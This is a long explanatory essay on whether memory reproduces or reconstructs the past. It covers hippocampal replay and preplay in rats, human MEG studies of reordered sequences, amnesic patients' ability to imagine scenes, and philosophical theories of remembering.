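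In the weighted average that describes memory for colours, a category can gain weight even as it becomes a worse guide. Suppose that a trace has a variance of 100, and that the category predicts a picture's position with a variance of 400. The best estimate gives the category a weight of 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. A week later, the trace's variance has risen to 400 and the category's to 500. The category's weight has more than doubled, to 400/(400 + 500), or 0.44.

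Tompary and colleagues couldn't show statistically that the influence of the schema grew more in the one-week group than in the one-day group. Nobody placed new pictures on the first day, so the schema could have strengthened overnight and faded afterwards. People may also have placed a new animal by thinking of particular animals they remembered, which wouldn't require a separate schema.

### How recall changes memory

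Tarder-Stoll and colleagues cite evidence that people retain material better if they retrieve it than if they study it again. They also cite evidence that repeated retrieval makes people rely more on meaning and less on how things looked. Someone who often tells the story of a party may therefore remember it for longer, but her memory may become more like a summary.

How people think about a memory can affect later brain activity without affecting accuracy. In the 2026 study *Memory Traces Reflect How They Were Last Accessed*, Qi and Coutanche had people learn pairs of words and images, and later think about each item in terms of its particular features, its category or a broader theme. Participants then did equally well in all three conditions on a recognition test in a scanner, but the researchers could tell from activity in visual areas and the hippocampus how people had previously thought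 about an item.

This doesn't establish that the original trace had changed, despite the paper's title. The scanner measured activity during recognition, when people may have been drawing on both an intact trace of the first session and a new trace of the second. Either a changed trace or an additional one would make it hard to recall the original event alone.

### Both, in varying proportion

Tarder-Stoll and colleagues conclude that people both reproduce and reconstruct the past, in varying proportions. This is plausible, but it could be untestable. If we can tell which version of a memory was strongest only from what the person recalled, no result could contradict the claim that the strongest version determines what is recalled.

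If recall combines replay and reconstruction, brain activity during recall should resemble the original activity less as a memory ages, and less when the event closely fits what the person already knew. Where the resemblance is weaker, people should make more errors that fit their schemas, meaning their general knowledge of similar events. In a heavily reconstructed memory, the schema should come to mind first, then the gist, then the details. Asking people for details should strengthen the resemblance.

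Some evidence fits the idea that details and schemas compete. Tompary and Davachi (2017), in *Consolidation Promotes the Emergence of Representational Overlap in the Hippocampus*, found that when original patterns returned more strongly in the hippocampus, the patterns for related memories overlapped less. Other evidence suggests that details and schemas don't always compete. In one experiment that Tarder-Stoll and colleagues discuss, stronger schematic patterns in the prefrontal cortex while people watched film clips predicted better memory for the clips' details, perhaps because people could attach the details to a schema.

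The results from the tour and the mask fitting are also awkward for the theory. If people rely more on schemas as memories age, we might expect more errors after long delays, but accuracy barely changed. Perhaps people used schemas to fill in details that happened to be true, or perhaps they left out whatever they had forgotten. A researcher could tell these apart by staging a tour that breaks the usual pattern, such as one of a gallery with no labels, and checking whether people report seeing labels a year later.

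"Varying proportion" is ambiguous too. It could mean that a woman reproduces one birthday party and reconstructs another, or that she reproduces the lopsided cake from a party and fills in the singing from general knowledge. It could also mean that her memory of a single detail, such as the colour of the icing, is a compromise between her trace and the usual colour. The claim that the strongest version governs recall suggests that she recalls one version or the other, in which case her repeated answers about the icing should cluster around two colours, the one she saw and the usual one. If she averages them, her answers should form one cluster in between. The theory needs to specify whether the versions compete or blend.

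Nagy, Orbán and Wu, in *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory* (2025), treat memory as compression, in which the brain saves space by discarding the details that matter least. They criticise earlier theories of this kind for assuming that the brain already knows the regularities of its world and can dismiss surprises. A brain that is still learning has a reason to keep surprising details, because they may show that its expectations are wrong. By this reasoning, the oddest parts of a story should last longest, but Bartlett's readers tended to drop or explain away whatever puzzled them.

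## What does the hippocampus replay?

Neural replay is the closest thing in the brain to playing back a recording. Researchers know where a laboratory rat has been, so they can compare the sequences of activity in its hippocampus with its movements. Some sequences match, but others follow routes the rat never took, including some it hasn't yet had a chance to take.

### How to read a path from firing cells

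Many cells in the hippocampus fire mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists call these place cells. A cell's place field is the area where it fires. As a rat runs, its place cells fire in the order that it reaches their fields.

Neural replay tends to happen during sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of activity that the hippocampus produces when a rat sits still or enters slow-wave sleep. In each burst, many cells fire almost together, and the electrical signal around them oscillates at roughly 140 to 250 cycles a second. In the rats that Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded, these bursts lasted 74 milliseconds on average and came 1.7 seconds apart.

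To decode a path, researchers first record the cells while the rat runs, and work out each cell's average firing rate at each position. Write *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* for the rate of cell *i* at position *x*. They then divide a burst into bins of length *τ*, often 10 or 20 milliseconds, and count the spikes *n<sub>i</sub>* from each cell in each bin. If the cells fire independently and at random around their average rates, the probability of each position given these counts is:

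$$p(x \mid n) \propto p(x)\left(\prod_i f_i(x)^{n_i}\right)\exp\left(-\tau\sum_i f_i(x)\right)$$

Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second at the left end of a track and once a second at the right end, and another cell does the opposite. If the first cell fires once in a time bin and the second stays silent, the left end is 20 times as likely as the right.

Repeating this for every bin gives a series of positions, which may or may not form a path. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay of novel environments* (Breffle, Germaine and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a path by how well position correlates with time and by the largest jump in position between neighbouring bins. Random firing will sometimes look like a path, so researchers scramble the data many times and count how often the scrambled versions score as well. Some researchers skip the decoding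 and compare the order in which cells fire in a burst with the order of their fields on the track.

### From repeated patterns to new routes

Wilson and McNaughton measured whether pairs of cells fired together, rather than decoding paths. They recorded between 49 and 74 cells in each of three rats during sleep, then foraging, then sleep again, for about 20 minutes each. Cells with neighbouring place fields fired together while the rats ran, and they fired together more in the sleep afterwards than in the sleep before. Pairs with separate fields showed no such increase. The effect was stronger during ripples and faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, meaning about a third of it remained after that time.

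Comparison with the earlier sleep shows that these cells hadn't always fired together. But the measure didn't capture the order in which they fired, so the result would have been the same if they had fired backwards or in random order. Later experiments, described in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, found that place cells do fire in a similar order during sleep.

Even replay of a route that a rat ran may not be a sped-up recording, because a recording would keep the rat's pauses. According to *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, decoded paths in waking rats move at a steady speed, 15 to 20 times the animal's average, even when the animal moved irregularly.

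In *Hippocampal replay is not a simple function of experience*, Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2010) studied rats that ran up the central stem of a figure-eight maze and turned left or right. In some sessions, the rats had to turn the same way on every lap. While they paused for food, their hippocampus often replayed the other side of the maze, even after more than ten minutes on the current side. Replay of the other side was more common when the rats had seldom been there.

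Some sequences ran straight from the top left corner to the top right, a route no rat had taken. IGERT, the programme that funded Gupta's training, explains in *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal* that these sequences played part of one path forwards and then part of another backwards, or the reverse.

Each half of such a shortcut was familiar to the rats. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015), Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues tested a path that rats had seen but never walked. Four rats ran up the stem of a T-shaped track, where a transparent barrier kept them out of both arms. The researchers put food in one arm while the rats watched, let them rest for at least an hour, and then removed the barrier. They used the order in which cells fired as the rats ran along each arm to interpret the bursts of firing recorded during the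 rest.

Of 1,628 bursts, 120 (7.4%) matched the order for the arm with food. Scrambled data matched 4.9% of the time, equivalent to about 79 bursts. For the arm without food, the rate was 4.4% against an expected 4.2%, which is no real difference. The result for the arm with food is statistically strong, but it amounts to only about 41 more matches than chance would produce, and nobody can tell which of the 120 matches arose by chance.

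The paper's reviewers noted that backward sequences were as common as forward ones, although a rat preparing to walk to the food should mostly need forward ones. They asked the researchers to tone down the claim that the brain was constructing a desired path.

### Reordering in people

In people, researchers look for similar sequences with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) taught 21 people a rule for putting scrambled pictures into a "true" order. The next day, people saw eight new pictures scrambled in the same way. They might see C then D, later A then B, and finally B then C. From these pairs, they could work out the order A, B, C, D. Then they rested for five minutes.

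The researchers had trained a decoder to recognise each picture from brain activity. At best, it was right 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight pictures. During the rest period, activity for the pictures tended to follow the order A, B, C, D at intervals of about 40 milliseconds. They found no sign of the order in which people had seen the pictures. When they linked one of the sequences to a reward, its replay began to run backwards, as replay in rats more often does after a reward.

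These people had seen every neighbouring pair, so a chain of simple associations could have produced the whole sequence. In a second study of 22 people, no picture appeared directly before its true successor, and participants had to use the rule to place each one. Their brain activity still followed the true order.

But in both studies people answered questions about the true order before they rested, so they had already thought about the pictures in that order even though they had never seen them that way. The resting brain may have repeated a conclusion they had already reached. The results are still incompatible with playback of what people saw, but they don't show that replay did the reordering.

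Liu and colleagues also found activity that represented a position in a sequence, such as second place, regardless of which picture was there. This activity came about 50 milliseconds before the activity for the picture itself. This suggests that the brain represents order separately from contents, which would let it apply an old order to new things. The position activity ran in reverse order before people had seen the second day's pictures.

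MEG can't record single hippocampal cells, so the link to neural replay in rats is based on similarities, such as the speed of the sequences and their reversal after reward.

### Sequences that come before the experience

Dragoi and Tonegawa (2010) reported that while rats rested or slept before running on a new track, their place cells fired in the same orders as they later did on the track, more often than chance predicts. Neuroscientists call this preplay.

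Preplay may occur because the hippocampus already contains cells that tend to fire one after another, and uses them to map whatever place the rat visits next. This would not require the rat to foresee the track.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues looked for this kind of preplay too. Before their rats had seen any of the track, 4.1% of bursts matched the stem, as expected by chance. Their reviewers objected that this contradicted Dragoi and Tonegawa, who had found preplay in rats that had been shown nothing and offered no reward. But a second analysis of the same bursts was close to significant (p = 0.053), so the experiment may have been too small to detect a weak effect.

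Laboratory rats also grow up in box-shaped cages, where they could learn about straight walls and corners before they ever run on a track. Farooq and Dragoi (2024) therefore raised rats from birth inside translucent spheres 58 centimetres across (*Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics of rodent hippocampal...*). At about 24 days old, five of these rats and five from ordinary cages slept for about 90 minutes and then ran on a straight track for the first time.

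Both groups showed preplay of the track, but the sphere-reared rats showed less of it. Matching sequences became more common in both groups after the run. The sphere-reared rats' cells also distinguished less clearly between the two ends of the track, and four days of running on straight tracks removed most of the differences between the groups. So preplay of a straight path doesn't require experience of straight edges, although such experience seems to make more sequences available. The spheres did not remove all relevant experience, though, because a rat walking around the inside of a ball still passes through places in a continuous order.

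Breffle and colleagues showed that preplay could arise without a stored map. They simulated a network, assigned its cells at random to overlapping clusters, and connected only cells that shared a cluster. To simulate running, they gave all the cells signals that weakened with distance from each end of the track. Cells in the same cluster responded similarly to these signals, so their place fields tended to be close together. To simulate sleep, they removed the location signals. Activity then spread between clusters through the cells they shared, and decoding this activity often produced a path along the track.

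The network had no information about the track when it produced these sequences. Breffle and colleagues ran the same analyses on recordings from rats on a new W-shaped track, and the simulated place fields had properties broadly similar to the rats'. Real preplay may have another cause, but its existence alone doesn't show that the brain has a ready-made map of space.

### Rehearsal or planning?

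Wilson and McNaughton favoured the idea that replay helps the hippocampus pass information gradually to the neocortex. Gupta and colleagues' findings contradict the simplest version of this idea, which predicts that an animal will mostly replay what it has just done. The findings fit better with a modified version, in which replay might maintain memories that the animal isn't otherwise using.

Others think replay helps an animal decide what to do next. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* found that rats replayed an efficient path before they started to use it, and that this replay was necessary for the new behaviour to become stable. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from five rats in a maze that forced them to approach a goal indirectly, by choosing between pairs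 of platforms. When the rats were still, their ripple sequences pointed towards the goal more than they followed paths the rats had already taken.

An experiment with an eight-armed maze tested the two ideas against each other. Four rats had to find the arm that gave a large reward and keep returning to it until the reward moved, which happened after 4 to 15 rewards. Before each choice they waited at a port for 2 to 20 seconds, so the researchers could compare what a rat replayed with where it went next.

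While the rats were searching, about 20% of their replay of distant places before a choice was of the arm that had held the previous reward, compared with 12.5% if all arms were equally likely. Two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to choose slightly more often than chance, and the arm a rat had just visited appeared less often than chance. After the rats had found the new reward and were returning to it regularly, they still replayed the old location most. Replaying an arm did not change how likely a rat was to choose it.

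These results are better explained by replay maintaining memories than by replay planning the next move, at least in this task. But the rats were well practised and may not have needed replay to plan. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reviews the evidence and finds support for both roles.

Planning could also extend beyond the next choice. In a theory by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw, each replayed step updates the animal's estimate of how good an action is, and the brain replays the step with the highest product of gain and need. Gain is how much the update would improve the animal's choices at that place, and need reflects how often the animal expects to be there.

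*Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) extends Mattar and Daw's theory, which assumed that the animal knows its surroundings, to animals that don't. Suppose one lever gives a reward 51% of the time, and another probably does so about 50% of the time but could be much better or worse. By pulling the uncertain lever, the animal gives up very little expected reward and may learn that this lever is better. On this account, replay helps an animal work out which parts of the world are worth exploring. The paper supports this with simulations, which yield predictions for future experiments.

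### Producing sequences from context

In *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026) object that the brain can't plausibly know how useful a replay will be before it happens. Their model produces sequences without calculating value.

While the model learns, it links each item, such as a place on a track, to a context, which is a mixture of what came just before. During replay, the context changes with each reactivated item:

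$$c_t = \rho\,c_{t-1} + \beta\,c_f$$

Here *c<sub>t</sub>* is the current context, *c<sub>f</sub>* is the context linked to the item, and *ρ* and *β* set how much of the old context remains and how much of the new one enters. The first item is random in simulated sleep and usually near the animal's current location in simulated waking rest. The item brings back its context, the context makes some other items more likely, and the model draws one of them. This repeats until the model draws an irrelevant item or stops by chance, which has a probability of 0.1 at each step.

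Places that the animal visited in succession have similar contexts, so the sequence usually follows a real path. But a place where two routes meet has links to both, so a sequence can arrive along one route and leave along the other, producing a shortcut like those in Gupta's rats. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* also produces such shortcuts, partly because chance affects which stored experience it selects next.

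Zhou and colleagues' model links rewarded items to their contexts faster and makes replay less likely to start with well-practised items. These features would help to explain why rats replay rewarded places and neglected routes. The second feature is partly a fix, because models of this kind otherwise replay what they have learned best. Nobody knows how the brain would implement it. Zhou and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general patterns in many experiments, without fitting the exact numbers.

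### The hippocampus as a generative model

In *The hippocampus as a generative model*, Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) propose that the hippocampus infers the latent variables behind what an animal senses, and that in neural replay it generates new examples from them. These examples could help the animal plan and also serve as training data for the brain.

When researchers changed the colour of a box's walls from black to white, a rat's place cells kept firing in the same locations but at different rates, as if the hippocampus still represented the same box. Larger changes can give the cells a whole new map. Some cells also fire differently on the same stretch of a maze depending on whether the rat will turn left or right at the end, so they can't be responding to location alone.

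Damage to the hippocampus also affects such inferences. Rats learn that a sound predicts a shock, and then quickly learn that it no longer does. When they return to where they got the shocks, healthy rats freeze at the sound again, as though they had learned about two separate situations, but rats with hippocampal damage don't freeze.

The evidence for generation comes mostly from replay, so replay can't independently confirm the proposal. Nalluru and colleagues accept that an animal could draw new sequences from an ordinary mental map, but argue that a generative model better explains how it does so. Researchers could test this by checking whether sequences occur as often as a learned model would predict. A model of a rat's own habits would most often generate the routes the rat uses most. Gupta and colleagues found no preference for these routes within a session, and concluded that replay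 reflected all the physically available paths. If replay samples from a model, that model may therefore represent where the rat could go rather than where it usually goes.

Zhou's model joins experiences through shared contexts, whereas a system that stores order separately from contents can put pictures in the right order even if they never appeared together. The activity representing positions in Liu and colleagues' second study fits such a system. But people had worked out the true order before resting, so they could also have formed new associations between the pictures, and replay could have followed those.

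### Programs in replay

Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with programs in replay*, make the strongest claim about what replay can build. They propose that the brain uses replay to reason, by combining known elements into a structure in which each has a role. In "Lucy eats watermelon", for example, Lucy is the subject, and someone who knows her role can work out what will be in her stomach.

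The 29 participants learned a network of 12 pictures, then an operation for each picture. Some operations changed a feature of a cartoon face, such as its hat. Others checked a feature to decide which picture came next. On the third day, participants saw a starting picture and a face, and had up to 20 seconds to work through the operations in their heads. For example, someone who started at the newspaper with a face in a crown had to swap the crown for a fedora and move to the spaceship. The spaceship's operation checked the hat, so the fedora led to the piano, whereas a crown would have led to the key.

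During this time, MEG detected brain activity representing the pictures along the correct path in sequence, about 80 milliseconds apart. These sequences appeared only on trials that people later answered correctly. Less accurate participants also replayed incorrect paths. Activity for the operation followed the activity for each picture within about 60 milliseconds, and further activity seemed to reflect the results of the operations.

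This goes beyond a shortcut in a maze, because the correct path depended on a face that changed along the way. However, people had learned every link between the pictures on the first day, so only the choice and combination of links was new. The experiment also doesn't show that the sequences produced the answers. People might have reached the right answer some other way and then replayed the path within the same 20 seconds. To settle this, researchers would need to disrupt the sequences and see whether people reason worse.

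### Old elements and the limits of decoding

All these new sequences draw on something that already existed. Gupta's rats had run both parts of the shortcut, and Liu's and Veselic's participants knew all the pictures. Ólafsdóttir's rats had never entered the arm with food, but they had seen it. In preplay, the track is entirely new to the animal, but the cells and at least some of the connections between them already exist.

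These methods would struggle to detect anything other than recombined old elements, because a decoder can choose only among the places or pictures that researchers used to build it. If a resting rat's hippocampus represented a place unlike any the rat had visited, the decoder would either match it to part of the track or produce a scatter of positions that researchers would dismiss as noise. The evidence that replay recombines old elements is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does nothing more.

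The choice of method also affects how common replay appears to be. Most studies find identifiable sequences in roughly 5% to 45% of ripples. The decoder in the eight-armed maze experiment allowed the represented position to move at any speed or stay near the animal, and found continuous paths or places in about 95% of ripples. The review *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* uses the more neutral term "offline sequential activity" for sequences that may or may not repeat an earlier experience.

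## Do remembering and imagining use the same machinery?

The hippocampus of a resting rat can produce activity that represents a route the rat has never taken, but the rat can't report whether it is remembering, planning or imagining. People can describe what they imagine, so researchers can count the details, ask where they came from, and see which ones disappear after brain damage.

One of the first clues came from K.C., a patient who suffered a head injury in a motorcycle accident. He couldn't recall any specific event from his past, and his mind went blank when he tried to imagine what he might do in the future. His general knowledge was intact, according to *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022). The psychologist Endel Tulving suggested that people need episodic memory to imagine their own futures. But K.C.'s brain damage was widespread, so his case couldn't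 show which part of the brain mattered. H.M., whose surgery had removed much of the hippocampus, seemed to have a similar problem. When someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial", as *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* recounts. Nobody published a formal study of his imagination, however.

### Recombining details or building scenes

In 2007, two pairs of researchers proposed explanations of why remembering and imagining might fail together. In Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis's constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, people imagine future events by recombining details from past ones. On this view, keeping details separable in memory is useful because the future seldom repeats the past exactly, but it also means that people can mix up details from different events when they try to remember.

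Demis Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire proposed scene construction theory. They argued that the hippocampus builds a coherent spatial scene and holds it in mind. Remembering a party, imagining one and planning a route home all require such a scene. Its details could come from particular events or from general knowledge.

Suppose a woman imagines next year's birthday party in a park. Schacter and Addis would emphasise that she takes the details from different memories: the cake from one party, her sister from a Christmas dinner and the park from a recent walk. Hassabis and Maguire would emphasise that she arranges them in a scene, with the cake on a table, her sister behind it and the trees in the distance. She could easily be both combining remembered details and arranging them in space.

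The theories differ more clearly about hippocampal damage. If the hippocampus mainly recombines details of past events, damage should cause less trouble when general knowledge can supply the details. If it mainly builds scenes, damage should make it harder to imagine any scene, including an invented castle, but people should still be able to rearrange ideas that don't need a scene.

### Amnesic patients and new scenes

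Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested five people whose amnesia came from damage to both hippocampi, along with ten matched healthy people. They asked each person to imagine ten scenarios, making up something new rather than describing a memory. Seven were commonplace settings such as a beach, a pub and a museum, and three were possible events in the person's own future, such as meeting a friend.

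The patients averaged 27.5 on a richness scale from 0 to 60, and the healthy people averaged 45.1. The patients mentioned fewer people and objects, fewer sensations, and fewer thoughts and actions. They also made less than half as many statements about where things were. Afterwards, people chose statements that matched their experience, such as "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" or "it was a collection of separate images". These choices were combined into a coherence index, with higher scores for more coherent scenes, which averaged 0.1 for the patients and 3.7 for the healthy people. Yet the patients rated their scenes about as vivid as the healthy people rated theirs, and no harder to imagine.

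The patients might have had trouble finding suitable details rather than putting them together. To check this, the researchers gave one patient pictures of relevant objects, along with sounds and smells, and left them available while he imagined. He did no better. This favours the scene construction explanation, although the result comes from one person.

The healthy people rated their scenes as unlike their memories, with an average of 2.0 on a scale where 5 meant "exactly like a memory", so they were probably not retelling real events. But the ratings don't measure how many details came from real events, because people can use a detail without recognising it.

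One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as healthy people did, despite dense amnesia. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) tested a second patient with a similar profile, Jon, whose amnesia began early in life. Both men had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, and both could imagine rich, coherent scenes. The remaining tissue was active in brain scans, so it may have been enough for imagining but not for normal memory. Sinéad Mullally, Hassabis and Maguire later scanned P01 while he imagined scenes and found activity in what was left of his right hippocampus. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that he needed the tissue to imagine them.

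### The dispute with Squire's group

Larry Squire and his colleagues in San Diego have repeatedly found that patients with hippocampal damage can imagine normally. In 2010, they reported that such patients could describe possible future events as well as healthy people. In 2015, Soyun Kim, Squire and colleagues found that patients did well on tests of scene construction but badly on tests of memory. Johnson, in *Deconstructing brain systems involved in memory and spatial skills*, reports Squire's observation that Alzheimer's disease usually begins in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, yet patients complain about their memory and not their spatial skills. Squire's later paper, *Preserved capacity for scene construction and shifts in perspective after hippocampal lesions*, again reported that scene construction was intact.

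Squire's group thinks that the hippocampus is needed to form memories and to retrieve fairly recent ones. People could then imagine a beach without it, using general knowledge and old memories held in the neocortex. On this view, patients who can't imagine scenes may have undetected damage elsewhere. Maguire and her colleagues can reply that patients who imagine normally may have enough working hippocampus left. Measuring the size of an injury doesn't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show how well the surviving tissue works.

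The results may also depend on the test used. In 2010, Donna Kwan and colleagues reported that H.C., a young woman with developmental amnesia, had difficulty imagining future events. Another group tested the same woman and concluded the opposite in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*.

One task that helps to separate the two theories comes from *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014), which asked patients with damage to both hippocampi how events might have turned out differently. The patients tended to avoid alternatives that required picturing a spatial scene, but they could add elements, recombine them and change the order of events about as well as healthy people. So the hippocampus isn't necessary for every kind of recombination. This is some evidence against a broad version of the simulation hypothesis, but Schacter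 and Addis were mainly concerned with details from people's own pasts, which the task didn't require.

### Scanning past and future events

Addis, Alana Wong and Schacter scanned healthy people in 2007 while they remembered past events and imagined future ones. People saw a word, such as "dress", pressed a button when they had an event in mind, and filled in the details for the rest of a 20-second period. Much the same regions were active in both tasks, particularly while people filled in details. These included the hippocampus and parts of the default network, a set of regions that is often more active when people attend to their own thoughts than to their surroundings.

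But someone who is asked to imagine next summer's holiday could remember last summer's and change the date. Addis and her colleagues therefore designed a recombination task. People first described many of their own memories, each involving a person, a place and an object. The researchers shuffled these details, so that someone might later have to imagine an event with her brother, a library and an umbrella, each from a different memory. People imagined some of these events in the future and others in the past.

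Remembering and imagining still shared a network, so recycled memories couldn't explain the overlap. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, describes two subsystems that the researchers found within this network. One, which included the back of the hippocampus and visual areas, was more active for remembered events. The other, which included the front of the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex, was more active for imagined events, whether they were set in the future or the past. This second subsystem therefore seems to have more to do with imagining than with the future. *Defining imagination*, another review, suggests that memories of real events include richer surroundings, while imagined events take more work to put together.

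The extra activity in the front of the hippocampus could also come from people storing the event they have just imagined. In 2011, Victoria Martin and colleagues used the recombination task and later tested people's memory for the events they had made up. The front of the hippocampus had been more active for the events that people later remembered.

### What the overlap could mean

Remembering and imagining could activate the same brain regions because they draw on the same stored information. The woman needs her knowledge of the lopsided cake both to remember the old party and to put a similar cake in the new one, even if she uses different processes for each. The overlap could also come from a shared method of building a scene from parts such as the cake, the table and the guests. Or both tasks might require effort and inward attention, as other difficult tasks do.

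Researchers can partly rule out effort as the cause of the overlap by comparing remembering and imagining with other demanding tasks, such as making up sentences. Shared details are harder to rule out. The recombination task ensures that people imagine a new event, but they build it from details in their own memories, so some overlap would be likely even if the brain assembled memories and imagined events in completely different ways. A better test of assembly would use the same details twice, once as an unconnected list and once in a scene.

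*Cortical midline involvement in autobiographical memory* (Summerfield, Hassabis and Maguire, 2009) compared brain activity when people remembered real events and events they had imagined. Eighteen people described recent events from their lives and invented others, then recalled them all in a scanner a week later. Real personal events produced more activity in parts of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain's midline. So brain activity differed between the two kinds of event even though the task was the same. But the real events had happened about 22 days before the scan on average, whereas people had imagined the others only 7 days before it, so the age of the memories could explain some of the difference.

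### Imagining and perceiving

Remembering and imagining might also share machinery because both reuse the brain's systems for seeing and hearing. In the simplest version of this idea, imagining a waterfall replays the brain activity that a real waterfall would cause.

In *Mental imagery and perception overlap within transmodal association networks*, Anderson, Salvo and colleagues (2026) tested how far imagining and perceiving use the same brain networks. Eight people each completed eight scanning sessions, in which they imagined things like an art studio or a couple arguing, looked at pictures, and listened to speech. The researchers mapped each person's brain networks separately, since averaging people together can blur networks that lie side by side. They also asked people what each prompt had brought to mind, because someone who imagines the sound of an argument may picture the couple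 as well.

Imagining scenes activated part of the default network, while imagining speech activated the language network. These networks also responded when people saw scenes or heard speech, and most of the overlap between imagining and perceiving was in these networks rather than in the neighbouring visual and auditory areas. An earlier version of the paper, *Distinct distributed brain networks dissociate self-generated mental states* (2025), reports that the pattern held for scenes in six of the eight people and for speech in all eight.

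The method may have understated the overlap in visual areas. To find regions that respond to scenes, the researchers subtracted the activity produced by pictures of faces, objects and made-up words. Early visual areas respond to all of these, so the subtraction removed some activity that imagining might have shared. Rodrigo Braga, the senior researcher, says in Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) that the study refines the theory of sensory reinstatement but doesn't refute it.

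Recordings from single neurons show that seeing and imagining also share cells. The Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026) describes an experiment on 16 patients with electrodes in their brains. The researchers recorded nearly 1,000 neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, which represents visual objects, while the patients looked at 500 pictures. When the patients imagined some of these objects, nearly half of the same neurons became active again. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, a commentary on the study, adds that the objects' visual features explained this activity better than their meanings did.

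The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the ventral temporal cortex comes several stages after the areas that first process what the eyes see. The patients had also just seen the objects they were asked to imagine, so they were partly remembering, and the experiment can't show whether the same cells would support imagining something new.

Early visual areas are active during imagery, but this activity differs from activity during vision in more than strength. *A transformation from vision to imagery in the human brain* (2025) measured how many independent ways, or dimensions, activity varied in from one picture to another. Imagery had about half as many dimensions as vision, and they pointed in different directions. The imagery dimensions could account for only 25% to 50% of the variation in activity during vision.

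### Memory and creative thought

Psychologists often test creativity by asking people to think of unusual uses for an ordinary object, such as a brick. This tests divergent thinking, in which there are many possible answers. In 2015, Kevin Madore, Addis and Schacter briefly trained people to recall a recent experience in detail before giving them this kind of test. People thought of more uses after this training than after control tasks. The training didn't improve their scores on a convergent test, in which each problem has one right answer.

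People might do better after the training because they remember more uses they already know. In 2007, Ken Gilhooly and colleagues asked people to think aloud during a similar test. The first answers tended to be uses people remembered. Later answers more often came from strategies, such as imagining the object taken apart, and were more often new to the person. So listing more uses after the training doesn't by itself show that memory helped anyone invent something.

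Brain stimulation provides more direct evidence of a shared cause. In 2020, Preston Thakral and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left angular gyrus, a parietal region strongly connected to the hippocampus. People imagined future events in less detail and produced fewer ideas on a divergent-thinking test than when another site was stimulated. But the pulses could have affected something besides memory that both tasks need, such as attention to one's own thoughts.

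Melissa Duff and colleagues reported in 2013 that patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage also scored lower than healthy people on both the verbal and drawing parts of a standard creativity test, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* links such results to the need to combine existing ideas rapidly. But Mullally and Maguire's patients could recombine elements well enough when they thought about how events might have gone differently. Perhaps they managed this because a story supplies many of the elements, whereas someone thinking of a new use for a brick has to search for them.

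### Is memory necessary, and is it enough?

The best evidence that imagining depends on the hippocampus is that most of Hassabis's patients performed poorly when asked to imagine scenes, but Squire's results leave that dependence in dispute. The claim that imagining depends on remembering is even harder to support, because P01 and Jon could imagine scenes despite very poor memory for events. Normal episodic recall is therefore not necessary for rich imagining, at least in people with plenty of general knowledge. Some stored knowledge surely is necessary, since nobody could imagine a pub without knowing anything about pubs.

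Episodic memory doesn't seem to be enough for imagining the future either. People with semantic dementia gradually lose general knowledge but remember recent events fairly well. In 2012, Muireann Irish and colleagues found that these patients could describe recent events much better than they could imagine future ones. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* argues that general knowledge is essential to both remembering and imagining. People may remember a recent event as a particular arrangement of details, but to imagine a new one they need to know how such events usually go.

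A stronger claim is that imagining requires nothing beyond episodic and semantic memory and the processes that retrieve them. To support this, researchers would have to trace every part of an imagined scene to something the person had learned, and show that the processes used in recall could produce the new arrangement. The recombination task doesn't do this. It supplies a person, a place and an object, but people add many other details whose origins nobody checks. Asking people where those details came from wouldn't fully solve the problem, since they often misidentify the source.

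Experiments on mice allow tighter control over what goes into a new memory. Ramirez and Liu created a false memory by reactivating one trace during a new shock. In 2015, Noriaki Ohkawa and colleagues created one from two stored traces, using light to reactivate the cells for a harmless box and for an earlier shock at the same time. The mice came to associate the two without experiencing either again. But the researchers chose which traces to combine, while a woman who imagines a party in the park has to choose them herself.

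## Is remembering a kind of imagining?

If people build both remembered parties and imagined ones from stored material, perhaps remembering is just imagining the past. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian defends this view, the simulation theory. Its main rival is Martin and Deutscher's causal theory, which holds that a person remembers an event only if her own experience of it helped produce the memory. Most defenders of both theories now accept that people partly construct their memories, but they still disagree about whether remembering requires this causal link.

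### Martin and Deutscher's conditions

In Martin and Deutscher's best-known example, someone asks a painter for an imaginary scene, and he paints a farmyard that he believes he has made up. It closely matches a farm he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher held that he is remembering the farm without knowing it. If they are right, something counts as a memory because of where it came from, even if it doesn't feel like one and the person doesn't believe it is one.

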